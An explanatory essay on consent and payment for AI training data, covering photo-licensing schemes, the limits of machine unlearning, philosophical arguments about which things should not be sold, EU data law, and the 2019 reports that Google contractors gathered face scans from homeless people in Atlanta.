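# Consent and payment for AI data, and where they fall short

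## What consent and payment are meant to settle

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from training data, which consists of text, images, sound or other records that people have made. An image generator learns from photographs and drawings, and a chatbot learns from books, news articles and online conversations. AI companies collected much of this material from the open web without asking anyone, and authors, actors, photographers and newspapers have objected. Many people think the companies would do nothing wrong if they asked first and paid. Consent-and-payment schemes, which do both, now cover photographs, books, voices and faces.

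In early 2026, DataForce, a branch of the translation company TransPerfect, ran a small scheme called the *Ronia Raw Photo Collection*. DataForce paid photographers $1.50 for each unedited picture that passed its quality check. It gathered the pictures for a client that wanted to develop AI with them, and its recruitment page did not name the client. Contributors had to be adults living in the United States, and they could send old pictures or take new ones. DataForce wanted some pictures in pairs that matched except for one object, which appeared in only one of them.

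The photographers kept full ownership, and DataForce promised that the client would use the pictures internally and would not publish or distribute them. This is a licence, a contract that permits stated uses of a work without transferring ownership. People can also license their likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. Some of the Ronia pictures showed people, but the $1.50 went to the photographer. DataForce accepted photos from public places, or of identifiable people, only if they were taken in one of 28 listed states. Gavilan, in *Get Paid for Your RAW Photos But Beware the Hidden Risks*, attributes these limits to privacy and data protection concerns.

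Ronia was an opt-in scheme, so the client could use a picture only after the photographer had chosen to send it. Under an opt-out rule, a company may use the picture until the owner objects. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive leans toward opt-out for the automated mining of text and data, since rights holders who want to refuse must reserve their rights in a machine-readable form or in their terms of service. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has long worked on internet standards, says in Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) that rights holders keep the same capability on paper, but that the change to opt-out is "a significant practical shift in power".

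Opt-out rules have respectable precedents, such as organ-donation policies that let doctors take organs from a dead person who never registered an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, defenders argue that these policies respect people's authority over themselves so long as opting out stays easy. Critics answer that silence counts as consent only where convention makes it so, as when a patient lets a nurse approach with a syringe. Opt-outs for AI training are hard to justify on either view. Salvaggio (2024), in *Context, Consent, and Control*, points out that no single registry of objections binds every company, so each new model may bring another form to find and fill in. Companies also have little reason to make the form clear, since they gain when people give up on objecting.

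### When agreement counts

The tests for a proper agreement come mostly from medicine. Bioethicists call consent valid when the person is competent to decide, has the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. European data protection law also requires consent to be specific to a use. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) discusses the law's wording, "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". Research ethics also gives participants the right to withdraw from a study at any point.

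The Ronia project raised few concerns about competence or voluntariness. DataForce excluded minors and threatened nobody. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty contrasts valid consent with the case of a prisoner who joins a research study because an officer threatens him with undeserved imprisonment. An offer of money usually carries no such threat. On one popular account, a proposal is coercive only if refusing it leaves the person below some baseline, and a photographer who ignored DataForce lost nothing.

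The information requirement is harder to settle, because patients regularly misunderstand what doctors tell them and philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires real understanding or only proper disclosure. Dougherty approaches the question through responsibility. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian takes a short cut across the site and gets hurt. Unless the officials warned him, they cannot defend themselves by saying that he chose to walk there. Similarly, a doctor who conceals that an operation will make a patient sterile cannot point to the signed form if the patient would have refused had he known. Someone who breaches a duty to help another person decide cannot use the decision as a justification if the breach explains it.

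Under this principle, the validity of consent can differ between people selling photographs. Suppose DataForce was obliged to tell its contributors who the client was. A hobbyist who would have sent the same files to anyone still consented validly, although DataForce was careless with him. A professional did not consent validly if he would have refused on learning that the client was building a rival to stock photography.

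Even an honest contract may not specify how data will eventually be used, because that use may not exist yet. Gerald Carter founded Diversity Photos, an archive of pictures of communities that stock photography had overlooked, and in 2018 he licensed it to Adobe for sale through Adobe Stock. The contract allowed Adobe to use the pictures for "developing new features and services". In 2023 Adobe launched Firefly, an image generator, and told Carter that the 2018 agreement covered training on his archive. He says in PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) that nobody offered him a way to opt out. An arbitrator decided all but one of his claims in Adobe's favour. Carter dropped the last because, he says, he would have had to pay $24,000 for a review of whether he could afford the arbitration. He has asked a court to set the award aside. Adobe did not respond to PetaPixel,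 so this account comes only from Carter.

Medical ethics accepts some ignorance of the future. A volunteer in an early drug trial can validly consent before anyone knows the side effects, but the volunteer does know which drug the researchers will administer. Carter knew that Adobe would offer his pictures to customers, and on Adobe's reading he had also agreed to help build a product that generates pictures like them. The arbitrator's ruling may be a sound reading of the contract, but the 2018 signature is very weak as consent to that use.

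### Taking data back out of a model

A person who gives consent can normally take it back. Räty (2024) explains in *The Value of Uptake* that revoking consent puts the other party back under the old obligation. A photographer who changes her mind can ask a company to delete her files. Deleting them is easy, but removing what a model has learned from them is much harder.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, in small steps over many examples. Afterwards, no single parameter holds a particular picture. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that there is no way to cleanly locate a training example in the parameters and delete it. A company can instead remove the example from the data set and train a new model from scratch, but this is often too expensive for the largest models.

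Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data from a model with less computation than retraining. Let D be the training data, F the part the model should forget, and A the training procedure, which is partly random. Retraining from scratch without F produces A(D without F). An unlearning method instead alters the finished model, A(D). The method is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as the retrained ones, which is a stricter standard than good behaviour on a list of test questions.

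Most practical methods aim for less. A common one changes the parameters to increase the model's errors on F, while a second term in the calculation limits its errors on the remaining data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, that this can damage the model's general abilities. They also distinguish between deleting a record, blocking an output, and removing the record's influence, which are easy to confuse. A model that no longer reproduces a text may still hold information that a determined user can extract. In one comparison they describe, a method suppressed the unwanted material strongly but scored badly on privacy because its results differed from those of a retrained model. It overtook a rival when the scoring left out privacy. Later updates can also restore the record's influence, and outside firms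 that the operator cannot inspect may hold copies of the data. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, the fundamental limits of unlearning remain largely unknown.

Full retraining would not give an unhappy photographer everything she might want either. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spider-Man could still produce something that resembles him, because models generalise from other material. Similarly, a photographer whose work is no longer in the data set may still see pictures very like hers. A company can realistically promise only to collect withdrawal requests and honour them together when it next trains a model, which leaves existing models as they are. Anyone who licenses data for training should therefore treat the decision as close to permanent, so the quality of the information beforehand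 matters more than it would for a deal that either side could undo.

### Consent as a waiver

Even if an agreement meets all of these conditions, the use may still be wrong. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that consent is a kind of waiver. A trainee hairdresser, for example, owes other people a duty not to touch their hair. Someone who agrees to a haircut cancels the duty owed to him, so the trainee no longer wrongs him by cutting his hair, but the trainee's other duties remain. Healey therefore thinks the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd claims too much when she describes consent as having the power to make an act right.

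Healey's examples show how an act can still be wrong after someone has consented to it. A woman lets a friend eat her salad, but the friend has promised someone else not to eat it, so eating it would still wrong that person. The owner of a great painting gives someone permission to destroy it, but destroying it may still be wrong, since there may be a duty, owed to nobody in particular, to respect great art. A patient agrees to either of two operations, but the surgeon wrongs him if she performs the one she believes is worse for him, because his consent did not cancel her duty to care for him.

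The same applies to data. A photographer who submits a street scene releases the client from its duty not to copy her picture, but she cannot release it from whatever it owes to a passer-by in the picture. Some kinds of data reveal far more about other people than a photograph does. Her agreement alone also does not release the client from a duty not to take unfair advantage of her. And if a society should keep some things off the market altogether, which the philosopher Michael Walzer calls blocked exchanges, a willing buyer and seller cannot decide between themselves what those things are.

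### The case for consent and payment

Defenders of consent-and-payment schemes can point out that, for most creators, the alternative has been companies taking their work for nothing. Asking also gives people control, and they want different things. Salvaggio, who has discussed AI with artists, archivists and officials, reports that some want nothing to do with mechanising creative work, some may be willing to share with open and non-commercial models, and others may accept any use. Neither a ban on training nor unrestricted training would respect all these preferences. Support for asking extends beyond those who favour a data market. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024), which calls for communities to manage data sets as shared resources, makes respect for the choices of creators and data subjects one of its six principles.

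Payment addresses a complaint about who benefits from AI data. In January 2025 Brookings published an estimate by the AI analyst Peter Csathy that the major companies had spent about $1 billion on licensing content, roughly 0.1% of what they expected to spend on AI. Payment also keeps material available to AI companies. According to the same article, a growing number of publishers, especially those with the best websites, block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. One publisher's representative said the block would stay until the companies offered a licensing agreement.

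Creative workers often add credit to these demands, in the slogan "consent, credit, compensation". Unlike a fee, a published credit can bring a photographer more work. Ronia offered no credit, and could hardly have done so, because the client was never going to publish the pictures.

The most developed economic argument for payment predates today's image generators. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, proposed treating data, at least in part, as the product of work. They argued that internet companies had come to regard data as something free that users leave behind, which neglected the users' part in making it.

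Lanier and Weyl explain in *Should we treat data as labor?* how the present arrangement keeps pay for data low. A few very large companies acquire most of the data, which makes them monopsonists, the buyers' counterpart of monopolists. A monopsonist profits by holding the price down and buying less than a competitive market would. The result is unequal and, they argue, inefficient, because people who earn nothing from their data have no reason to supply more of it or improve it. They report evidence of this effect from Microsoft's internal data. Payment would also give people an income, and perhaps a sense of purpose, if AI took over their jobs. Since one user has no bargaining power against such a buyer, Lanier and Weyl look to competition, regulation and "data labor unions" that could strike and certify the quality of their members' data.

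Their examples were photo tags, voice commands and online reviews, which people produce in passing. A photographer's archive is a much clearer case of work. The argument also suggests that agreement and payment may not be enough. If a handful of buyers set the price, a seller may accept it freely, with full information, and still receive too little.

### Four questions

These arguments leave four things to ask about any deal for data.

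Was the consent good? The conditions of valid consent supply the test, with most of the strain falling on information, specificity and withdrawal.

Market rates are one measure of whether the price was fair. The Decoder's *Tech giants are on a billion-dollar shopping spree for AI training data* gives prices from 5 cents to $1 a photo, with one data broker quoting $1 to $2. The platform in VentureBeat's *Wirestock lets photographers and artists get paid when AI companies train* has paid from cents to $20 for a work. By that measure $1.50 was a reasonable offer. PetaPixel's *This AI Company Wants to Pay You for Your Photos* (2026) compares it with stock-photo royalties of cents to dollars per download, although a stock photo can sell many times over. Carter refused Adobe's offer of $1,173.93 for nearly 12,000 pictures, about 10 cents each. But market rates are a poor guide where a few buyers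 set them, and sellers rarely know what their pictures are worth to the buyer.

In Ronia's case, the others affected are the people in the pictures and the photographers who sent nothing. Gavilan raises the risk that these photographers will have to compete with the tools that the pictures help to build.

Another question is whether the data should be for sale at all. Hardly anyone would object to selling a landscape photograph, but a scan of someone's face and recordings of a people's language are harder cases.

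## Arguments that some things should not be sold

Many people think it is wrong to sell a kidney, even if the seller is fully informed, under no threat and well paid. Philosophers have spent four decades trying to justify that reaction, mostly for votes, organs, sex and surrogate pregnancy. They object to commodification, which means treating something as an item for sale, with a price and exchangeable for others of its kind. As Panitch (2025) explains in *The Double Bind Revisited*, they would condemn certain sales even if everyone had equal resources to bid with and fully consented. Because they accept markets in general, they must explain why kidneys should not be sold when ordinary goods can be.

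Most of these arguments were written before AI companies began buying data on a large scale. Two kinds of data can be used to test how far they apply. One is a post on a public internet forum, such as advice about repairing a boiler. The other is a face scan detailed enough for software to pick the same face out of a crowd.

### Money outside its sphere

Michael Walzer argued in *Money and commodities*, a chapter of *Spheres of Justice* (1983), that the meaning a society's members share about a good determines how they should distribute it. Medical care should go to the sick, for example, and public office to the qualified. Money has its own sphere, where it properly buys things like yachts and holidays. Walzer called a good dominant when people who hold it can use it to command goods in other spheres. He had little objection to one person owning a bigger yacht, but he did object if the owner's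 wealth also brought gentler treatment from judges and more attention from politicians.

Blocked exchanges protect the other spheres from money. Walzer's list includes human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, basic freedoms, jury duty, prizes, and love and friendship. It also includes desperate exchanges, which societies limit with measures such as minimum wages. In one of his examples, from the American Civil War, Congress let conscripted men buy their way out for $300 in 1863, and riots followed in New York. Most of the rioters could not have raised the money, but Walzer also objected that the law had put a price on a service citizens owed one another. He described a similar overreach in Pullman, Illinois, where the railway-car manufacturer George Pullman owned the whole town and ruled its residents as their landlord. Walzer argued that owning the houses gave Pullman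 no right to govern the people in them.

Walzer's argument gives little reason to object to selling boiler advice, because people have always sold writing and the buyer gains no improper power over anyone. Selling face scans is closer to the Pullman case. A company with enough scans can build software that identifies strangers in the street, a power that many societies would give only to the police, within legal limits. If a company can get that power with money alone, then money is buying political power. The problem would be just as serious if people had given their scans away, because it comes from what the company acquires.

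Walzer's reliance on shared meanings is a weakness here, since face scans are too new to have a settled meaning. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstood how money influences what goods mean, and that people should re-examine those meanings. A society used to unlocking phones and boarding planes by face might come to see a scan as ordinary property. Walzer's method would then give few grounds for complaint, although the company would have the same power over strangers.

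### Things that belong to the self

In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued that some things should be market-inalienable, meaning that their holders could give them away but not sell them. Some property is fungible, such as a jeweller's stock of rings, and its owner loses nothing by receiving its market value instead. A widow's wedding ring is personal, because she has built part of her life around it and no sum would replace it. A person's politics, family ties, sexuality and bodily integrity are even more closely tied to the self. Radin's reason for restricting sales was that people who come to see these as detachable goods with a price adopt a poorer idea of what a person is.

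Radin thought that strong feeling alone does not make an attachment worth protecting. A robber baron may identify with his empire, but she thought this reflected a bad conception of the person. She admitted that no formula identifies which attachments deserve protection.

Radin argued that letting people who dislike such sales decline to take part is not enough, because for some goods the sold version drives out the unsold one. She called this the domino theory. She did not think this always happens, since people love their homes even though houses have prices. She feared it most with babies. If parents could sell them, buyers would pay more for some eye colours and predicted IQs, and parents who would never sell a child would find themselves estimating what theirs might sell for.

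Radin also saw that a ban can harm the people it aims to protect. Selling sex may harm a poor woman, but a ban that takes away this income without relieving her poverty may harm her more. Radin called this the double bind. Redistributing wealth and power would ease it, but lawmakers have to choose some rule in the meantime. For prostitution she recommended incomplete commodification, in which the sale is legal but pimping, recruitment and probably advertising are not. She considered a similar rule for surrogacy, under which no court would force a surrogate who changed her mind to hand over the child, but she cautiously preferred to allow surrogacy only if the surrogate was paid no more than her expenses.

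A face is a personal attribute, and a market could price faces by their features, much as Radin feared a market would price babies. A developer short of elderly faces, for example, would pay more for wrinkled ones. The domino effect still seems unlikely, because fashion models have sold pictures of their faces for generations without changing how people see their friends. A company that buys a whole forum gets both fungible and personal posts. Advice about boilers is fungible, while a mother's account of her son's death is personal to her in a way that money does not capture.

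Radin's middle course suits data better than it suits most of her own examples. Lawmakers could let people license their scans but forbid brokers to resell them, and courts could refuse to enforce a licence against someone who regrets it. This last protection would be weak in practice because it is hard to remove the influence of someone's data from a trained model.

The economist Kenneth Arrow reviewed Radin's later book, *Contested Commodities* (1996), in *Invaluable Goods*. He saw no clear reason to think the state would judge which goods are deeply personal better than people deciding for themselves in a market. He also thought the evidence unclear on whether the way people talk about things changes how they behave. This is a serious problem for the domino theory, which predicts that it does.

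### Valuing in the wrong way

Elizabeth Anderson gave a more precise account of what it means to value something as a commodity, first in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990) and then in her book *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She pointed out that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. For example, they love a child, respect a colleague and use a hammer. In her account, commodities are the things that people properly value by using them.

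Anderson identified five norms that govern the exchange of such goods. Dealings are impersonal, so buyer and seller need no relationship beyond the sale, and egoistic, so each side may look after its own interests. The goods are exclusive, meaning the buyer can keep others from enjoying them. Sellers serve wants without asking about the reasons behind them. Dissatisfied customers go elsewhere instead of arguing for change, which social scientists call choosing "exit" over "voice".

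Surrogacy was Anderson's best-known example of misapplying these norms. A commercial surrogacy contract requires a pregnant woman to suppress any love she comes to feel for the child, and Anderson thought that treating her pregnancy as a mere service failed to respect that love. The contract also lets adults trade parental rights for their own benefit, when parents should hold those rights in trust for the child. Anderson thought freedom requires a wide range of ways to value things, and that a society in which everything is for sale offers fewer of them, so she did not regard limits on such contracts as a loss of freedom.

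A developer who buys ten thousand face scans values them only for their use and treats them as interchangeable. That alone is hardly an insult, since a passport office treats faces in much the same way. Anderson's distinction between exit (being able to leave) and voice (having a say) is more useful for data. Markets can be impersonal without being oppressive because an unhappy customer can leave. Someone who sells a face scan cannot take it back from a model that has learned from it, and has no say in what the model does. Someone who sells advice about boilers as training data is in the same position, although the advice reveals nothing about him.

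### Unfair sales and corrupting ones

Michael Sandel reached a wide public with *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) and a Boston Review essay on the same theme. He distinguished two objections to selling some things. The fairness objection concerns sales that people make under inequality or dire need. A peasant who sells a kidney or a cornea to feed his starving family may not be acting voluntarily, and in principle the remedy is to improve his circumstances. The corruption objection holds that buying and selling degrade certain goods, even when the bargaining is fair.

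Sandel's corruption argument moves from easy cases to hard ones. Money cannot buy a friend, since a hired friend is something else. It can buy a wedding toast, and one website charged $149 for a custom speech, but the newlyweds would probably value the toast less if they found out. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one, but Sandel thinks the sale may still diminish it, as it does the toast. Elsewhere he suggests that payment may make people less willing to do the same thing for free.

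The fairness objection applies to face scans whenever the seller is desperate, but rarely to forum posts. The corruption objection is harder to apply to either. A bought wedding toast loses value because the couple believed the best man had written it, whereas a developer gets the same use from a face scan whether the person sold it or gave it away. Forum posts would be more like the toast if payment affected the writing, since people trust a stranger's advice about boilers partly because he has nothing to gain by it.

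Panitch doubts that money drives out other motives, even in the cases Sandel and Anderson discuss. Surrogates negotiate their terms and also often report deep satisfaction at helping someone start a family. A father may sell his kidney to pay for his daughter's heart operation. She adds that claims that markets damage human flourishing depend on a particular view of the good life, which a liberal state should not impose on citizens who disagree about it.

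The philosopher Debra Satz answered Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*. She observed that a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that the price measures its worth, and that a liberal society lets people give tasteless toasts. She suspected that inequality explains more of the public's reaction than corruption does. Sixty people had recently taken part in a chain of kidney transplants, in which donors gave kidneys to strangers so that their own relatives would receive one. Most people who recoil from kidney sales accept such chains, although both are forms of exchange. In a chain, a rich patient cannot buy a place ahead of a poor one.

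### Four marks of a noxious market

Satz had already built a theory on that idea. *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), describes four features that make a market objectionable. Two concern the people who trade. They may have weak agency, because they lack important information or because someone else decides for them, as parents do when they send a child to work. Or one party may be so vulnerable that it would accept almost any terms. The other two are consequences. A market may do extreme harm to individuals, as when a grain market leaves people starving, or to society, by which Satz chiefly means damage to people's ability to deal with one another as equals.

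A market that scores high on any of these can be noxious, whatever it trades in. Satz's example is the diamond trade that funds civil wars. People find it abhorrent because of the wars and the powerlessness of their victims, not because of the social meaning of diamonds.

Better information may remedy weak agency in a market, and redistribution may remedy vulnerability. Satz reserves outright bans mainly for markets that undermine equal citizenship, such as a market in votes. The poor would sell their votes to the rich, but she would object even without that imbalance, because citizens vote to govern themselves together and a purchased vote no longer shows what the voter thinks is best for the country. In a later essay, *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023), she adds that people who sell their votes trade something they "do not fully own as individuals".

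By these standards, selling boiler advice is nearly harmless. The writer may not foresee what a model will do with it, but few people are desperate to sell a paragraph, and the sale can do him little harm. Selling a face scan can do badly by every standard. The seller may be poor, and she cannot know what later buyers will do with the scan or what software will be able to do with it in ten years. Satz (2019) notes in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values* that no market can specify claims for every possible state of the world, and this problem is acute for scans. A stalker or a fraudster could use one against her.

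The harm that selling something does to society depends on how many people sell it. Satz makes a similar point about child labour. One poor family may gain by sending a child to work, but when many do, adult wages fall, and poor parents can then hardly afford to keep their children at school. Likewise, one face scan contributes almost nothing to face recognition, but millions can help make the software reliable enough to use in every shop and street. People who refused to sell their scans would then lose their anonymity too.

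Panitch considers Satz's theory the most promising of those based on equality, but objects that Satz never settles how equal people's shares of a good must be to secure their equal standing. Face scans raise a similar problem, because someone has to judge how much surveillance citizens can live under and still be equals. Still, Satz's criteria distinguish the scan from the post more clearly than any other test here, and they don't require a theory of what a face means.

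### "If you may do it for free"

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject these arguments. Their book *Markets Without Limits* (2016) defends the thesis that "anything you may permissibly do for free, you may permissibly do for money", which they also put forward in *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (Cato Unbound, 2015). They agree that nobody may sell slaves, nuclear weapons or child pornography, but only because nobody may have them. They also accept that circumstances can make a sale wrong, such as selling a baseball bat to a man in a murderous rage, but giving him the bat would be wrong too.

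Brennan and Jaworski use "market" for any voluntary exchange of goods or services for something of value, according to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who dislikes the idea of kidneys going to the highest bidder may accept a scheme in which a public agency pays every donor a fixed sum and allocates the organs by medical need. Brennan and Jaworski count that scheme as a market too. They think most objections are to how a particular market works, and that a better design can meet them.

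"Markets without Symbolic Limits", by Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, disputes the claim, which it finds in Anderson and Sandel among others, that some sales express disrespect. It argues that the meaning of money varies from place to place. Among the Merina of Madagascar, it reports, a husband shows respect for his wife by giving her money after sex. If paying for kidneys would save lives, the paper argues, a society that regards payment as an insult has a strong reason to change that convention.

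The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who does not share their libertarian politics, supplied much of the evidence that money and intimacy can mix. *Morals and Markets* (1979) traces the history of life insurance in the United States. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought it sacrilegious to profit from a death, but by the end of the century insurers had persuaded the public that a responsible father bought a policy. *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) describes how payment and affection routinely coexist among couples, carers and families. Zelizer calls the opposite assumption, that the two contaminate each other, the "hostile worlds" view. But the people she studies also take care to match the payment to the relationship. A wife who accepts housekeeping money from her husband would be offended if he paid her an hourly wage for her company. Zelizer's evidence therefore weakens the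 domino theory, but it gives less support to the idea that any form of payment is acceptable.

Bans can also hurt sellers, a problem Radin raised. In Panitch's account, a ban on paying surrogates can leave them more exploited than before, because the doctors, lawyers and agencies involved still earn their fees. People often cite exploitation and commodification together as reasons for prohibition, but Panitch argues that the two conflict. Bans can also fail to stop the trade. Satz notes that nearly every country prohibits kidney sales and that a black market thrives anyway.

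If Brennan and Jaworski are right that people may sell whatever they may give away, a woman who may let a university scan her face for nothing may also accept $20 for it, and the boiler adviser may sell what he has already given away. Banning only the payment would be perverse, since companies would get for nothing what they might otherwise have had to buy. The thesis still leaves room to object to some sales, but if selling a scan is wrong because it helps to build a tool of mass surveillance, donating it is wrong for the same reason.

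### What the critics answer

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants Brennan and Jaworski two of their main points, that the symbolism of markets varies by culture and that it matters less than a market's benefits. But he denies that these points defeat the objection. A critic like Anderson is concerned with whether people value a good as they should, and changing the symbols would not correct a failure to do so. Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, replies to Brennan and Jaworski that a sale always expresses a preference for the money over the thing sold, regardless of convention. For example, a man who sells his friend's secret for $500 reveals how he ranks the friendship.

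Votes are a poor counterexample to Brennan and Jaworski, though critics often cite them, because, as Satz points out, citizens may not give their votes away either. Babies are a better counterexample, because the law lets parents give up a child for adoption but not sell it. Radin thought this difference was justified because she located the harm in thinking of a child as something with a price. Brennan and Jaworski defend payment in adoption too, so the disagreement is about whether the price itself does damage. Evidence like Zelizer's suggests that it often does not, though few people would want to test this on children.

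With face scans, payment probably matters most because it recruits people. An appeal for volunteers may bring in a few thousand people, most of whom can easily say no, while an offer of $20 will attract far more, starting with the poorest. Brennan and Jaworski could fairly answer that companies have also collected faces on a huge scale by taking photographs from the web without paying anyone. Limiting the number of scans, or what companies may do with them, would address both methods.

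Panitch thinks selling women's intimate labour is unjust because it undermines the social bases of their self-respect, and that an ideally just society would not have it. But in present society, she regards rules about consent and fair terms as a reasonable concession to the double bind. Critics of commodification who accept the double bind should therefore stop dismissing such rules as an evasion.

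### Data and organs

The most prominent official attempt to put personal data in the same category as organs came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises EU institutions. In December 2015 the European Commission had proposed a directive on contracts for digital content, such as films, apps and social media accounts. The draft would have given consumers legal remedies for faulty products even if they had paid no money, provided they had "actively" supplied personal data as "counter-performance", the legal term for what one side gives in return.

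In *Opinion 4/2017* (2017), the EDPS supported the remedies but rejected the comparison with payment. It argued that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and that personal data cannot be a mere commodity. It said that a market in personal data might well exist, as one "tragically" does for live human organs, but that lawmakers should not give it "the blessing of legislation".

The EDPS also had practical reasons. People who pay with money know what they are giving up, but people who pay with data have to rely on privacy policies full of vague phrases like "improving consumers' experience". It was also unclear how a company could refund data. The draft covered only data that people actively provided, so a company could avoid the rules by silently tracking its users instead. The EDPS suggested that the rules cover services whether or not anyone had paid for them, as European data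 protection law already did.

In a joint letter published in May 2017, the industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2017) accepted part of this argument, agreeing that the directive was the wrong instrument for regulating personal data. That objection is about which law should apply, and it does not depend on the comparison with organs. The final directive, adopted in 2019, was a compromise. Lawmakers dropped the term "counter-performance" and stated in the preamble that personal data cannot be considered a commodity, but they still gave remedies to most consumers who supply data in return for a service.

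The appeal to fundamental rights proves less than the EDPS supposed. The same EU charter protects property and free expression, and people can sell houses and newspaper articles, though not their right to own property or to speak. Similarly, under European law, a woman who licenses a scan of her face keeps the right to see it and to withdraw her consent. *Some Reflections on Dignity as an Alternative Legal Concept* offers human dignity as another basis for the unease about data markets. But as Panitch observes of arguments from dignity in general, a slave suffers the same degradation whether his owner bought him or received him as a gift. Likewise, someone whose face a company copied without paying keeps no more dignity than someone who sold the company a scan.

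A person who gives her data to one company can give the same data to another. The EDPS itself mentioned this difference between data and money, and it also separates data from organs. Selling a kidney requires surgery and leaves the seller with a permanent injury, which is one of the main reasons for banning kidney sales. Selling a scan of one's face causes no such injury. Data sales also don't create the competition between rich and poor patients that troubled Satz, because everyone can have a copy of the same file, whereas a kidney can go to only one patient.

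Selling a face scan is also worse in some ways than selling a kidney, because the scan can be copied. A surgeon can transplant a kidney only once, and the seller knows that day what she has lost. The buyer of a scan can duplicate it, pass it on and combine it with other records, so any harm may come years later from a company she has never heard of. Unlike a kidney, the scan can be used to identify her and track where she goes for as long as she looks like herself, and she cannot replace her face as she would a stolen password.

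Being able to sell the same data more than once doesn't guarantee a better income. Unless the licence forbids resale, each buyer can sell copies in competition with the original seller, and the price falls. An exclusive licence prevents this, but the seller can no longer offer her data to anyone else. If the licence is also permanent, she can never sell the data again, which makes this the kind of data sale most like selling a kidney.

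Selling personal data is in some ways more like selling a vote than selling an organ. In *Privacy Is Power* (2020), the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls for an end to the trade in personal data, which she lists with votes and organs among the things that should not be sold. Someone who sells a vote is not physically harmed and can vote again at the next election, and most of the damage falls on other people. The same may be true of selling a face scan, though hardly of selling advice about boilers. But societies also forbid citizens to give their votes away, so a similar rule for face scans would have to ban donations too.

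## Face scans bought from homeless people in Atlanta

In 2019, Google's purchase of face scans for its upcoming Pixel 4 phone became a scandal. Owners would be able to unlock the phone by looking at it. To improve the software, Google had hired contract workers through Randstad, a Dutch staffing agency, to scan the faces of volunteers, who each received a $5 gift card. On 2 October, the New York Daily News reported that the contractors had sought out black people in several American cities, and that in Atlanta they had looked for homeless people in particular.

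### What the contractors said and what Google confirmed

The most serious claims came from anonymous former workers on the project. One said that the team in Atlanta had orders to find homeless people because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media", and that these people "didn't know what was going on at all". Both quotes are from *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report accusing company of targeting homeless*, a report by the Atlanta television station 11Alive. The worker added that no Google manager was present when the order came, according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019).

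Another contractor said teams in California looked for homeless people and university students, who would probably want the gift cards. Several people said Randstad managers had urged them to rush volunteers through the consent form and say that the phone scanning their faces was not recording.

11Alive also described a picture of people lined up around Woodruff Park in the city centre. A later Daily News story, *City worker saw homeless people lined up to get $5 gift card*, dated the line to May 2019. The pictures make it likely that the scanning took place there, but they cannot show what the contractors told the people waiting.

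Google confirmed that it had hired Randstad's contractors and had asked for a diverse sample of faces so that the phone would work for people of all skin tones. Two executives told colleagues by email that the alleged tactics were "very disturbing", without confirming that they had occurred, and that Google had instructed the contractors to be truthful about why it was collecting the data. A spokesman said that the company encrypted the scans, used them only for this research and deleted them once the research was complete.

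Google suspended the project immediately. Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to Google's legal chief, Kent Walker, that residents do not lose their "rights to dignity and respect" by becoming homeless. Randstad declined to comment. Google later told 11Alive that its investigation had found violations of company policy and that it was changing how it gathered face data. That admission makes the contractors' account more credible, but it doesn't show who gave the orders or whether anyone at Google knew.

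### Why Google wanted these faces

Google's stated aim, to make face recognition work better on darker skin, was respectable. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the software until scans of the same person give similar lists and scans of different people do not. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) explains that earlier systems were much less accurate on darker faces, partly because their training data contained too few of them. A phone with this fault might fail to recognize its dark-skinned owner, or unlock for somebody else.

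A company that looked only at its average failure rate could miss the problem. If the software fails for 1% of light-skinned users and 10% of dark-skinned users, and nine users in ten are light-skinned, the average failure rate is only 1.9%. A company that wants the same accuracy for everyone has to collect more scans of dark-skinned people, so the goal of fairness raised demand for those scans.

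Higher demand usually brings a higher price. If the contractors' account is right, the project instead kept the price at $5 and looked for the dark-skinned people most likely to accept it. In that case, the burden of correcting the bias fell on some of the poorest members of the group it had harmed. The goal of fairness did not require this. An Apple executive told Congress in 2017 that the company had developed its face recognition with more than a billion images, including scans from studies whose participants came from around the world and varied in gender, age and ethnicity.

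In Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*, Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, argued that nobody should try to make "this extremely invasive system" more accurate, because a biased justice system could then use it more easily against people of colour. The objection is weaker for a phone lock, which compares a face with one stored scan, than for a police search, which may compare it with millions. But better methods for one can help with the other.

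### Unfair deals that benefit both sides

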